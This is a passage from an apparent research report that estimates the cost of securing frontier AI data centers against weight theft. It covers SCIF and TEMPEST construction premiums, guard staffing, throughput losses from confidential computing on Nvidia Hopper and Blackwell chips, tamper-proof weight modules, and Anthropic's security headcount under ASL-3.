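| "Building enhancements" for IT and SCIF standards | $65 million | 9% |
| Building security, perimeter, visitor and vehicle control, construction security | $58 million | 8% |
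| Everything else, including water, sewers, site work and commissioning | $202 million | 27% |

If only the $58 million counts as security, protection made construction 8 percent more expensive. Including all the building enhancements raises the total to $123 million and the premium to 20 percent. The second figure includes some ordinary IT work, and a commercial site would have a fence and a guardhouse anyway, but other budget lines may also include some protection. *High Performance Computer Center (HPCC) 2*, a project page from the builder, Kiewit, describes a Fort Meade computing center with TEMPEST measures and protection against the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion, and the budget has no separate line for either.

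Comparing total prices gives a higher estimate. The classified center cost $14.3 million per megawatt in 2011, or $21 million to $26 million at today's prices. A modern AI data center costs about $12 million per megawatt of computing capacity to build, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, so the classified center was about twice as expensive. Much of the gap is probably unrelated to protection against spying, because the center was small by current standards, had to keep running while engineers serviced any part of it, and followed government design rules. A factor of two is therefore best treated as a high estimate of how much hardening raises the price.

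The NSA's Utah Data Center is better known but harder to use as a cost benchmark. The NSA's *Groundbreaking Ceremony Held for $1.2 Billion Utah Data Center* (2011) put the price at $1.2 billion, but the defense budget a month later listed $1.53 billion as already authorized. KSL's *NSA's Utah Data Center nearing final inspection* also put the nearly complete site at $1.5 billion, so the two early figures probably covered different items, and the gap between them is not evidence of an overrun.

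The site's capacity is also uncertain. A public radio report carried by WYSU (2013) said it required 65 megawatts, so $1.53 billion would be $23.5 million per megawatt. But Data Center Knowledge described a 30-megawatt first phase and a possible 35-megawatt expansion. If the $1.53 billion bought only the first phase, the price was $51 million per megawatt.

Perimeter fencing and a vehicle inspection facility account for about 1 percent of the total authorized for the NSA's Utah data center. Schneier's *NSA Building Massive Data Center in Utah* quotes congressional records that list $6.8 million for the fencing and $9.3 million for the inspection facility.

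### Why cost per square foot misleads

The 2011 defense budget also included a data hall for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency in Virginia. The hall cost $1,400 per square foot, almost eight times as much as the Alabama offices, even though the agency was only fitting out an unfinished room in an existing building. The money paid for raised floors, cooling, power distribution and fire protection for equipment drawing 150 watts per square foot.

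| Building | Price year | Price per square foot | Approximate price today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile Defense Agency offices, Alabama | 2011 | $179 | $270 |
| SCIF addition, Fort Gordon | 2011 | $271 | $410 |
| NSA operations building, Fort Meade | 2025 | $751 | $750 |
| Data hall fit-out, Virginia | 2011 | $1,400 | $2,100 |
| Utah Data Center, whole site | 2011 | $1,530 | $2,300 |

The Utah site cost more than eight times as much per square foot as the Alabama offices, but most of the difference comes from electrical and cooling equipment, not secrecy. Utah's building shells cost only $56 per square foot, while its electrical systems cost $649 million, more than half the price of the main facility. The cost per square foot also depends on which area is counted. Only 100,000 of the site's million square feet are data hall, and dividing by that area alone gives $15,300 per square foot.

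A better method starts with the share of a site's capital cost that goes on the building. If the building is a fraction *b* of capital cost and hardening multiplies its price by *m*, then

increase in total capital cost = *b* × (*m* − 1)

Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a gigawatt of computing capacity at $38 billion, of which $12 billion is construction, so *b* is 0.32. The construction figure includes land, substations, and power and cooling equipment as well as the buildings themselves. At the Foxconn prices that Wccftech reports for a site with Vera Rubin chips, everything except the racks makes up a similar 31 percent of the cost.

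The Fort Meade budget supplies the two values of *m*: 1.2 from its security items and 2 from its total price.

0.32 × (1.2 − 1) ≈ 6 percent, or $2.4 billion

0.32 × (2 − 1) = 32 percent, or $12 billion

With Epoch AI's recovery factor of 0.13 for buildings, the extra construction costs $310 million a year in the first case and $1.56 billion in the second, or 3.7 percent and 18 percent of the site's $8.5 billion annual cost.

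The formula works only if *b* and *m* apply to the same costs. The Corps' upper multiple of 3.7 is for offices. Applying it to all $12 billion of construction would add $32 billion, but this would assume that every transformer and chiller also became 3.7 times as expensive. At Fort Meade, the shells made up 7 percent of construction. The same share would be about 2 percent of an AI site's capital cost, so quadrupling the price of the shells would add only about 6 percent to that cost.

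The Corps' multiples can still be used to price secure floor space by the square foot. The guidance's worked example uses an ordinary office price of $252 per square foot, or about $380 today. The extra cost of a large SCIF, including security labor, is 1.5 to 2.7 times the office price, or about $570 to $1,020 per square foot today. Hardening all the buildings at a one-gigawatt site, assuming an illustrative 4 million square feet, would cost $2.3 billion to $4.1 billion. That corresponds to *m* between 1.2 and 1.35, and to 3.5 to 6 percent of annual cost.

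This range roughly matches the security items in the Fort Meade budget, even though the two methods share almost no inputs, so an *m* near 1.2 or 1.3 is better supported than 2. Neither method includes the cost of the shielded enclosure that the SL5 draft requires around each rack in a weight enclave.

### From a secure room to a hall of several hundred megawatts

A typical SCIF is an office with a few ducts and cables passing through its walls. A 300-megawatt AI hall has to take in that much electricity and remove the same amount of heat through a boundary that is supposed to have no gaps. The largest comparable classified facilities with public prices handle about a fifth of that load.

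Openings for air cooling are difficult to shield. A metal duct blocks radio waves only if their wavelength is longer than about twice its width. A duct 60 centimeters wide therefore lets through signals above roughly 250 megahertz. Blocking signals up to 10 gigahertz, the upper limit in the SL5 draft's rack specification, requires openings no wider than about 1.5 centimeters. Builders therefore fill the duct with a honeycomb of narrow metal tubes, called waveguides, which let air through but block the signals. The honeycomb also resists the airflow, so the fans need more power.

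Water can carry the same heat through a much smaller opening than air, and AI racks increasingly rely on liquid cooling. Water that warms by 10°C absorbs about 42 kilojoules per kilogram, so removing 300 megawatts takes just over 7 tons of water a second. At 3 meters a second, that requires about nine supply pipes and nine return pipes, each 60 centimeters wide. Each pipe has to pass through the shield without letting signals out, but there are few enough that engineers can design each crossing individually. The chillers and cooling towers can stay outside the shield.

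The transformers can go inside or outside the shield, and their location affects how much filtering the power supply needs. Every conductor that carries current through the shield needs a filter. At 415 volts, a common supply voltage inside data centers, 300 megawatts is a current of more than 400,000 amperes. At 34,500 volts, it is only about 5,000 amperes. Bringing power in at the higher voltage would greatly reduce the filtering, but the transformers would then be inside the secure area, where every maintenance visit requires vetted staff or escorts.

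Maintenance crews create the same problem elsewhere in the building. The Fort Meade design put the air-cooling units outside the raised-floor computer areas, so technicians can service them without walking among the computers. An AI developer could also put pumps and power equipment outside the computer areas, but not the racks. If a site with 3,557 racks needed one two-hour repair per rack each month, with two escorts present, the escorts would work about 171,000 hours a year, the equivalent of 95 full-time employees. At an assumed $250,000 each, they would cost $24 million a year, or 0.2 percent of the annual cost of a site with Vera Rubin chips. The repair rate is a guess, but even five times as many visits would add only about 1 percent to the annual cost.

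Dense racks make hardening cheaper because they need less floor space. At the 150 watts per square foot of the Virginia hall, 300 megawatts of equipment would fill 2 million square feet. About 1,100 modern racks, at about 280 kilowatts each, could carry the same load. At 50 square feet per rack, including aisles, they would fill about 55,000 square feet. Electrical and cooling equipment takes up much more space, but the SL5 draft requires Red Zones only for systems and workstations with access to protected information. A developer that keeps the support equipment outside could harden only a fraction of the 4 million square feet assumed earlier. The fixed crossings for pipes and cables would then make up a larger share of the cost.

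The amount of shielding is also open to judgment. According to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, a certified TEMPEST specialist assesses the risk on government projects and decides what shielding a SCIF needs. Stray signals weaken with distance, so a wide strip of guarded land around the halls might justify a lighter design. In the Corps' model, shielding adds 0.8 times the ordinary office price, including extra security labor. Shielding all 4 million square feet would cost $1.2 billion, or almost 2 percent of annual cost, so the decision on shielding could account for a third or more of the building overhead.

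### Guards and the comparison with nuclear sites

Nuclear weapons sites and nuclear power plants are natural models for a data center that has to withstand an armed attack, but their overall budgets are a poor guide to the cost of guards. The agency responsible for US nuclear weapons requested $27.44 billion in fiscal 2027 for its work on the warhead stockpile, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*. Most of a budget like this pays for designing, making and maintaining warheads, so dividing it by the number of sites would be almost useless for estimating the cost of protection.

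Counting guard posts gives a more useful estimate. At five full-time employees per post, a site with 20 posts would need 100 guards. If each cost an assumed $200,000 a year for pay, training, equipment and supervision, the total would be $20 million, or about 0.2 percent of the $8.5 billion annual cost of a one-gigawatt site. One percent would be $85 million a year, enough for 425 guards at 85 permanent posts. A force that size could suit a site that expects a military-style assault, but it is much larger than a site would need for checking badges and answering alarms.

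Guarding costs proportionally more at smaller sites. A 50-megawatt site might still need ten guard posts to cover its gates, perimeter and alarm response. Together, the posts would cost $10 million a year, more than 2 percent of the site's roughly $425 million annual cost. Guarding is therefore cheaper when protected computing is concentrated in a few large sites.

Regulation could raise the cost. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven US security regimes, including those for the nuclear and chemical industries. They judged that, of several options for AI, mandatory government standards would provide the most security and probably impose the highest costs on developers. Audits, inspections and security plans would add to the wage bill even if the number of guards stayed the same.

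### Designing protection in or adding it later

Specialists agree that it is better to design protection in from the start than to retrofit it, but they have published very few prices. IAPS and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* both favor early design without estimating how much it would save.

Contractors advise planning for shielding early in a project. Adamo Security's *Best practices for navigating TEMPEST requirements throughout the project life cycle* warns that if a builder starts work before the TEMPEST specialist has approved the design, and the specialist then requires waveguides in the ventilation, the result can be long delays, higher costs or a complete redesign. DAVIS Construction's *ICD 705 RF Shielding Requirements* (2025) recommends that owners allow time for testing and for repairs if the shielding fails, and that they coordinate the electrical, mechanical, IT and security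 trades early. Both companies have a commercial interest in early involvement, but the engineering argument is sound, because a finished AI hall already has hundreds of pipes and cables passing through walls that were not designed as a shield.

Construction is also slower on a secure site that is already operating, as the NSA noted in 2011 about a new operations building at Buckley Air Force Base in Colorado. Workers there needed clearances and escorts and typically did sensitive work at night or on weekends, and designers' limited access to the site could lead to surprises during construction. An AI developer that hardened a hall already holding protected models would face similar restrictions and might have to shut down the chips during the work.

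One retrofit has a public price, but its scope is unclear. A later Department of Defense spending plan lists $35.5 million for "SCIF Modifications" at the complex in Alabama that includes the Missile Defense Agency offices. The 2011 request for those offices was $58.8 million, or about $88 million today. The modifications would cost 40 percent as much as new construction if they cover only a building of that size, but a much smaller share if they cover the whole complex, which is several times larger.

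A developer unsure whether it will need SL5 can buy the protection in two stages. The Virginia data hall is a partial precedent, because the agency left a room unfinished during construction and did not pay for its power and cooling until it needed the space. An AI developer would instead install the continuous shield, the pipe and cable crossings and the entrance vestibules during construction, then add guards, alarms and escorts if it decides to switch to SL5. The early shielding work would cost at most the $1.2 billion calculated above for shielding every building, and much less if the developer shielded only the computer halls.

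## Protected computing on AI chips and the throughput it costs

Confidential computing uses features built into processors and AI chips to keep data encrypted or isolated while a program is using it. This helps protect a model from corrupt administrators and from intruders who have taken over a server's software, which walls and guards can't do. The protection slows the chips down because encrypted transfers take longer, and a chip waiting for data does no useful work.

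Published throughput losses range from under 1 percent to more than half. Differences in software explain much of that range, and differences in how much data travels between chips explain much of the rest. Most of the recent measurements come from companies that sell confidential computing. All of them are for Nvidia chips, either the Hopper generation (including the H100 and H200) or the newer Blackwell generation (including the B200 and B300). There seem to be no comparable public figures for Google's or Amazon's chips.

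### How a protected chip works, and where it loses time

**The isolated region.** In an ordinary server, the hypervisor (the software that divides a machine among its users) can read everything in memory. A protected server runs the developer's programs in a confidential virtual machine, and the main processor encrypts that machine's memory with keys the hypervisor doesn't have. The AI chip starts up in a confidential mode that blocks outside access to its memory. Data in the chip's memory stays unencrypted, so calculations run at almost full speed. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) measured large matrix multiplications on a protected B300 at 99.8 percent of the normal rate.

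**Attestation.** Before the developer releases the key that decrypts the weights, the hardware has to prove what it is running. Nvidia fuses a private signing key into each Blackwell chip at manufacture. The chip signs a report on its own state, the main processor signs a measurement of the software it loaded, and a verification service compares both with known-good values. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, this typically happens once, at startup, and adds no delay to individual requests. In tests, *EnclaveX* (2026), a system that manages attestation for protected models, added no slowdown beyond that of the confidential virtual machine itself.

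**Transfers between processor and chip.** The AI chip can't read the processor's encrypted memory directly, so the processor encrypts data into a shared staging area called a bounce buffer, and the chip fetches and decrypts it. On a B300, Yin and Wang measured a drop in transfer speed from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second. The drop matters most when a server loads a model. A protected B300 took 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model with standard software, but 8.4 seconds with a loader that Yin and Wang rewrote to use several protected channels at once.

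**Commands.** The processor sends the chip a stream of short commands, each of which starts one calculation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that issuing a command took 3.5 microseconds on an unprotected B200 and 15.7 on a protected one. A model may need about 180 commands for each step of its output, so the extra 12 microseconds per command add roughly 2 milliseconds to a step that might otherwise take 4 or 5. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the whole sequence once and replaying it with a single command. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, recording reduced the slowdown from 141 percent to 4 percent.

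**Reading back the output.** After each step, the chip sends the new token to the processor. An unprotected server prepares the next step during this tiny copy. In protected mode, the copy blocks the scheduling program, so the chip sits idle after each step until the next one is ready. Moving the copy to a separate worker thread fixes most of the problem.

**Links between chips.** When a model is too large for one chip, several chips share it and exchange partial results many times per token. Blackwell encrypts this traffic. On four B200s, Asad and Grunseid measured a 10 to 18 percent drop in link bandwidth and a fourfold delay on small messages. Protected mode also turns off a Blackwell feature that lets the switch between the chips add up their results. The switch is outside the trusted hardware, so the chips must do the additions themselves.

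Encryption may not be the main cause of the delays on these links. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) found that each small exchange took an extra 10 to 15 microseconds on Blackwell and 9 to 13 on Hopper, which doesn't encrypt its links. They attribute the delay to setup work in Nvidia's closed firmware. If they are right, faster encryption circuits would recover little of the loss, and only Nvidia could recover the rest.

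### What it costs to replace the lost output

If protection costs a fraction *f* of throughput, each chip produces 1 − *f* of its former output. Restoring the total takes 1 ÷ (1 − *f*) times as many chips, so

extra computing = 1 ÷ (1 − *f*) − 1

A 5 percent loss of throughput requires 5.3 percent more computing, a 20 percent loss requires 25 percent more, and a 50 percent loss requires 100 percent more. Some tests report longer running times instead, and those figures need no conversion. If each step takes 13 percent longer, the developer needs 13 percent more computing.

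The extra chips also need buildings, power and staff, so the percentage applies to the whole annual cost of a site. Epoch AI's model puts that cost at $8.5 billion for one gigawatt, so a 5 percent loss costs about $450 million a year. The lower estimate for hardening the same site's buildings was $310 million. If the owner later fills the site with Vera Rubin systems, the annual cost rises to about $11 billion and the same 5 percent loss costs $580 million, but the cost of hardening the buildings stays the same.

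Chips that wait more also use less electricity. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, a chip that lost 39 percent of its throughput drew 543 watts instead of 687. Electricity is only about 7 percent of a site's cost, so the saving is small.

If a developer spends 30 percent of its compute budget on weight enclaves, a 12 percent throughput loss there means it needs 13.6 percent more enclave computing to do the same work. This raises its total compute bill by about 4 percent (0.3 × 13.6).

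### Inference on one chip

A model that fits on one chip sends nothing over the links between chips, so the remaining losses come from commands and copies. On an H100, a Hopper chip, Chrapek and Copik (2025) measured losses of 4 to 8 percent in *Confidential LLM Inference*, and these shrank as the chip handled more requests at once and longer inputs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) compared two model sizes and found a fairly stable gap between protected and unprotected performance, but with protection, the larger model could reach its maximum load at fewer simultaneous requests.

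Blackwell results vary much more, and most come from three vendor teams: Asad and Grunseid at Confidential.ai, Yin and Wang at Phala, and Verma and Drean at Tinfoil. vLLM and SGLang are widely used programs for serving models.

| Chip | Model | Software and load | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | Llama 3.1 8B | Not specified | 8% | Verma and Drean |
| H200 | Llama 3.3 70B | Not specified | 1% | Verma and Drean |
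| H200 | Qwen3.6-27B | vLLM, default settings | 11% | Yin and Wang |
| B200 | Qwen3-8B | SGLang, unpatched, 16 to 64 requests at once | 34% to 39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200 | Nemotron-3-Super-120B | SGLang, overlapping of steps off, 16 to 64 requests | 2.8% to 1.7% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200 | Qwen2.5-72B | SGLang, patched, 1 to 32 requests | under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B300 | Qwen3.6-27B | vLLM, default settings, 128 requests | 21% | Yin and Wang |
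| B300 | Qwen3.6-27B | vLLM, overlapping of steps off, 128 requests | 9% | Yin and Wang |
| B300 | Gemma 4 31B | vLLM, 8 requests, 128-token prompts and replies | 22% | Verma and Drean |
| B300 | Gemma 4 31B | vLLM, 8 requests, 8,192-token prompts and 512-token replies | 11% | Verma and Drean |

Comparing the two Qwen results from the B200 overstates the patch's benefit, because they come from different models. The 72-billion-parameter model takes longer per step, so the fixed delays would have slowed it proportionally less even without the patch. Timings from before and after the patch are better evidence. On a single protected chip, the patch cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, matching the unprotected speed.

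Yin and Wang recovered less of the lost throughput on the B300. Changing one setting to stop vLLM from overlapping steps closed 57 percent of the gap between protected and unprotected throughput. A 30-line patch brought a heavily loaded chip to within 8.3 percent of its unprotected throughput. They write in their summary that the patch closes up to 92 percent of the gap, but they measured throughput at 92 percent of the unprotected level, which closes about half the gap. They ran most tests only once, so differences of a few points between their results mean little.

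The lowest B300 figure in the same study, a 1.1 percent loss with a 120-billion-parameter model, is of little use for budgeting. That test sent requests to the chip at a fixed, slow rate. A chip with spare capacity can absorb the delays from protection without falling behind, so the result doesn't show how much protection reduces capacity.

Faster chips tend to lose a larger share of their throughput to protection. With the same software and workload, throughput fell about 10 percent on an RTX Pro 6000, a slower Blackwell chip, and 26 percent on a B300, because only the calculations sped up, not the delays. If a step takes *T* milliseconds without protection and protection adds *d*, the developer needs *d* ÷ *T* more computing. A 2-millisecond delay adds 10 percent to a 20-millisecond step but 40 percent to a 5-millisecond step. Developers who buy new chips every few years will therefore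 have to keep improving their software to keep the loss from growing.

Some popular optimizations also work badly in protected mode. Speculative decoding speeds up a model by guessing several tokens and checking them together, but it needs more exchanges between the processor and the AI chip. Verma and Drean found that speculative decoding raised the overhead of protected mode on a single Blackwell chip from 21–26 percent to about 70 percent.

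### Inference across several chips

Frontier models are too large for one chip, so measurements on several chips are more relevant to a leading developer. The throughput loss on several chips depends on how the software divides the model. Tensor parallelism splits every layer across the chips, which must combine their results after each layer. Expert parallelism is for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token, and it puts different parts on different chips. It needs fewer of the exchanges that protection slows most.

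| Chips | Model | Software and load | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | SGLang, patched, 32 requests, 2,048-token replies | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | Same | 2.8% to 3.6% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | Same, but 128 requests | 5.4% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | Same, but 32 requests and 256-token replies | 14% | Asad and Grunseid |
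| B300s | Qwen3.5-397B | SGLang, patched, 4 to 256 requests | 1.0% to 7.5% | NVIDIA |
| 4 B300s | Kimi K2.6 | vLLM, 1 request | 41% | Verma and Drean |
| 4 B300s | Kimi K2.6 | vLLM, 128 requests | 27% | Verma and Drean |
| 8 B300s | Kimi K2.6 | vLLM, 1 request | 54% | Verma and Drean |
| 8 B300s | Kimi K2.6 | vLLM, 128 requests | 32% | Verma and Drean |

Nvidia advertises 98 percent of normal performance in protected mode, but its 14 published throughput results show an average loss of nearly 4 percent. Those results are still consistent with the independent vendors' results for patched software. The large losses with Kimi K2.6 came from a version of vLLM that nobody had adapted to protected mode. A frontier developer writes or heavily modifies its own serving software, so it could probably get closer to the patched results.

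Protection reduces throughput less for long replies than for short ones. Reading a prompt involves one large burst of traffic between the chips, whereas generating each token moves little data. A 2,048-token reply spreads the overhead of that burst over more tokens than a 256-token reply does. AI agents and reasoning models produce long outputs, so they would lose less throughput than a service that reads long documents and returns short labels.

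Long prompts can raise or lower the loss, depending on how the work is divided among the chips. With two-way tensor parallelism on four B200s, the loss for MiniMax-M2.7 rose from 9 percent with 4,000-token prompts to 14.5 percent with 32,000-token prompts. On eight chips without tensor parallelism, the loss for Qwen3.5-397B fell from 11 percent to 2 percent. Both tests used short replies and turned off some optimizations, so a production system should lose less. The developer can therefore reduce the loss by reorganizing the computation, although the arrangement that suits protected chips may not be the fastest on ordinary ones.

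### Training, and the missing measurements between servers

Training moves more data between chips than inference does, because the chips must repeatedly combine their results, and the patches that recover throughput in inference help less in training.

| Chips | Training run | Throughput lost | Extra computing needed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B200s | 43B mixture-of-experts model | 10% | 11% | Asad and Grunseid |
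| 8 B200s | 41B model, 16-bit arithmetic | 12% | 13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 8 B200s | 41B model, 8-bit arithmetic | 19% | 24% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 8 H200s | Gemma 4 31B, full fine-tuning | 18% | 22% | Verma and Drean |
| 8 B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, full fine-tuning | 21% | 27% | Verma and Drean |
| 8 B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 30% | 42% | Verma and Drean |
| 8 H200s | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 32% | 48% | Verma and Drean |

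LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. It does less calculation per step than full fine-tuning but needs much of the same coordination, so the delays take up a larger share of the time. Large training runs keep the chips busier, so the full fine-tuning and B200 results are better guides to the throughput they would lose.

The 8-bit result deserves less weight than the others because the 8-bit version seems to have been poorly tuned. Without protection, it took 14.5 seconds per step, compared with 13.95 for the 16-bit version. These times also conflict with Asad and Grunseid's explanation of the result, which is that 8-bit arithmetic shortens each step, so communication takes up more of it.

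Much worse figures still circulate. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, reported that protected training on four chips took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, a small model by current standards. Sending the data in larger batches reduced the GPT-2-XL figure to about three times. Verma and Drean point out that the multi-chip Hopper study available before theirs used emulated drivers, so these numbers are mainly of historical interest, though they do show how much encrypting many small messages one at a time slows training.

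Each of these tests used eight chips or fewer in one server, while a frontier-size run uses tens of thousands of chips across many racks. In an ordinary cluster, network cards read and write the AI chips' memory directly. Asad and Grunseid note that protected mode blocks this on their B200 system, so data leaving the server must pass through the processor and its bounce buffers. They didn't measure the effect.

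A rough calculation suggests that the loss from slower transfers between servers could be large. A 400-gigabit network card, a common choice for each chip in such servers, carries 50 gigabytes a second, but the protected path to the chip carries only about 10. If a training step spends 5 percent of its time waiting for data from other servers, and that wait becomes five times as long, the step takes 20 percent longer, on top of the losses within each server. Good software reduces much of this waiting by running calculations during transfers, but this is harder when transfers are slower.

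Two hardware changes could help. A new standard called TDISP would let AI chips and network cards exchange data directly with the confidential virtual machine, without bounce buffers, but the tested systems lacked the hardware and driver support it needs. Nvidia's Rubin racks extend encryption to all 72 of their chips, and the company's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes their performance as "comparable to unencrypted models". No public benchmark of a protected Rubin rack seems to exist. According to specifications published by VentureBeat, each Rubin chip calculates 2.5 times as fast as its Blackwell predecessor at low precision but has only twice the link bandwidth. Unless Nvidia has also shortened the fixed delays, they will take up a larger share of each step.

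### Why SL5 protection could cost more

All of these losses come from protection weaker than the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires, because commercial designs do not defend against physical attacks and Blackwell's isolation still depends partly on the main processor.

Closing these gaps could slow the chips further. Under the draft, each chip would cut off the processor's access to its memory before decrypting incoming data, and would restore access only after encrypting its results. This strict alternation resembles the blocked copies that reduced an unpatched B200's throughput by more than a third. Physical protection, such as sensors that trigger the erasure of secrets, would probably raise a chip's price more than it reduced its speed.

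The draft mentions two ways to stop an attacker from combining approved operations to leak the weights. The first is to have the chip's firmware verify the sequence of tasks, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that leaves the main processor out of the trusted hardware. The second is to merge many operations into a few larger programs and check that none of them can leak data. Larger programs need fewer commands, so this might reduce the throughput loss, but engineers would have to rewrite and recheck the programs whenever the model's design changed.

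Yin and Wang found that a customer renting part of a multi-chip B300 server can't verify the software controlling the switch between the chips, and has to trust the server's operator instead. NVIDIA says its confidential containers, which package programs to run in protected mode, also don't cover flaws in the application itself, or networks and storage outside the protected region.

Protected mode would also create some problems for researchers that throughput tests don't measure. It disables the tools that engineers use to see which calculations are slow, because the timings could also reveal secrets to an attacker. Some tools for studying a model's internal workings can't use recorded command sequences, and in Verma and Drean's tests, running vLLM without those sequences added 25 to 35 percentage points to the overhead.

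SL5 could reduce throughput by less than the measured losses, which come from systems that route encrypted traffic through a general-purpose processor. A chip that did this work in dedicated circuits could be both safer and faster.

### Hardware built to hold weights

The most ambitious proposal is a device designed from the start to keep model weights inside it, like the sealed unit that RAND suggested. More than 20 leaders and experts in AI and security ranked possible projects for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). They ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth.

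No one appears to have published a price or a speed for such a module, but chip prices suggest roughly what a developer could afford. A one-gigawatt Vera Rubin site has about 256,000 AI chips, which at Foxconn's prices cost about $126,000 each, including each chip's share of the rack. A hypothetical design program costing $500 million would add just under $2,000 per chip, or 1.5 percent, if one site bore the whole cost, and less if several sites or developers shared it.

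Better hardware could also pay for itself. If ordinary protected chips made training 11 percent slower, replacing the lost output would cost the site $1.2 billion a year. At Epoch AI's recovery factor of 0.24 for servers, that annual sum would pay for about $5 billion of equipment. The developer could therefore pay up to 16 percent more for racks that removed the slowdown entirely and still break even.

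Repairs might be a bigger problem than design. A module that erases itself when someone opens it is hard to fix, and it has to keep out even the technicians who could fix it. If sealing the hardware meant scrapping an extra 1 percent of it each year, the replacements would cost around $320 million, or nearly 3 percent of the site's annual cost.

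## What developers say they spend on security

AI developers know what they pay for security, so their figures are a useful check on estimates based on secure offices and chip tests. Anthropic has reported that in 2025 it expected 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on a single security standard. At current pay, those employees would cost the equivalent of about 1 to 2 percent of its compute bill. But the standard didn't cover the attackers that defense-grade security is meant to stop, and the staff figure leaves out the cost of buildings, equipment and slower chips.

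### Anthropic's 5 to 10 percent

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for matching safeguards to the dangers of the company's models. Until 2026, the policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, the level above the ASL-2 baseline, was mainly for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons capable of mass casualties. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic expected that meeting the ASL-3 security standard would take "roughly 5-10% of employees", counting both security and "security-adjacent" work.

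The company adopted the standard that same month, when it released Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), 5.2 percent of employees then worked in such roles, close to the bottom of the range. RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL3 is also a security team of at least 5 percent of headcount. Anthropic lists the RAND study among the guidance it draws on, so the match isn't independent evidence that 5 percent is enough.

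ASL-3 covers criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies and state programs that attack many targets at once with familiar methods. It excludes about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, as well as state programs that specifically target Anthropic. ASL-3 is therefore close to SL3 and well short of defense grade.

The ASL-3 standard also no longer covers theft by "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic removed them in version 2.2, reasoning that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risks ASL-3 addresses. The SL5 draft, by contrast, requires developers to vet these people, monitor them and have them work in pairs. The 5.2 percent figure therefore leaves out some of the most labor-intensive parts of SL5, although Anthropic already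 required a second person to approve each request for access to weights.

That approval rule was one of more than 100 new controls. Others limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights, block unapproved software on employees' devices and require extra review of sensitive code. Anthropic (2026) also plans to sweep for listening devices and use decoy files that look like model weights. A company can add most of these measures without rebuilding a data center or replacing its chips. Anthropic said the stricter code review had not slowed its engineers significantly, partly because its AI model helps review routine changes.

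### Converting staff into a share of compute

If security employees cost as much as the average employee, then

security staff cost ÷ compute cost = security share of staff × (total staff cost ÷ compute cost)

Anthropic's employee costs were $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an average of $106,920 per employee per month, according to *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). Those figures imply about 5,300 employees at roughly $1.28 million each per year.

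5,300 × 5% × $1.28 million ≈ $340 million a year

5,300 × 10% × $1.28 million ≈ $680 million a year

Anthropic was spending on compute at an annual rate of about $39.5 billion in the same quarter, so the security staff would cost 0.9 to 1.7 percent of that. This result depends only on the ratio of staff costs to compute costs, not on the estimated headcount.

The percentage is small because Anthropic spends almost six times as much on compute as on employees. If a company spent equal amounts on both, 5 to 10 percent of its staff would cost the equivalent of 5 to 10 percent of its compute spending.

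Even 0.9 to 1.7 percent may be too high for the staff alone, because the average includes some extremely well-paid researchers and probably stock awards, whose accounting cost rises with the company's valuation. The table adds a case in which each security employee costs $500,000 a year, the amount assumed earlier for RAND's SL4 team.

| Security share of staff | Employees | Cost at average pay | Share of compute | Cost at $500,000 each | Share of compute |
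|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 265 | $340 million | 0.9% | $133 million | 0.3% |
| 10% | 530 | $680 million | 1.7% | $265 million | 0.7% |

At 5 percent, Anthropic would already have more than twice the 100 or so security staff that RAND suggests for SL4. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic's security program also protects customer data, cloud systems and other intellectual property, and the company doesn't say how many people work on protecting weights. Still, it suggests that team size is not the main difference between ASL-3 and state-proof security.

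These figures also cover all security spending, including what developers would have spent without defense-grade security. If Anthropic would have had 3 percent of its staff in security anyway, going to 5.2 percent adds 2.2 percent of staff. At average pay, those extra people would cost about 0.4 percent of compute spending.

The staff share excludes software, equipment and outside contractors. If, for illustration, these cost as much as the staff, the total would be 1.7 to 3.4 percent of compute at average pay.

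The rent developers pay for computing already includes some security spending. Anthropic requires outside partners that run its models to have controls equivalent to its own, such as access approvals, audit logs and penetration testing (hired experts trying to break in). The partners' guards and engineers don't count toward Anthropic's headcount.

Renting also weakens the case for more expensive protection. Either side can end Anthropic's $15-billion-a-year contract with SpaceX with 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. A tenant that could lose a building in three months has little reason to pay for shielding that lasts 15 years. The landlord might pay for the shielding, but only if it expected other tenants to want it too.

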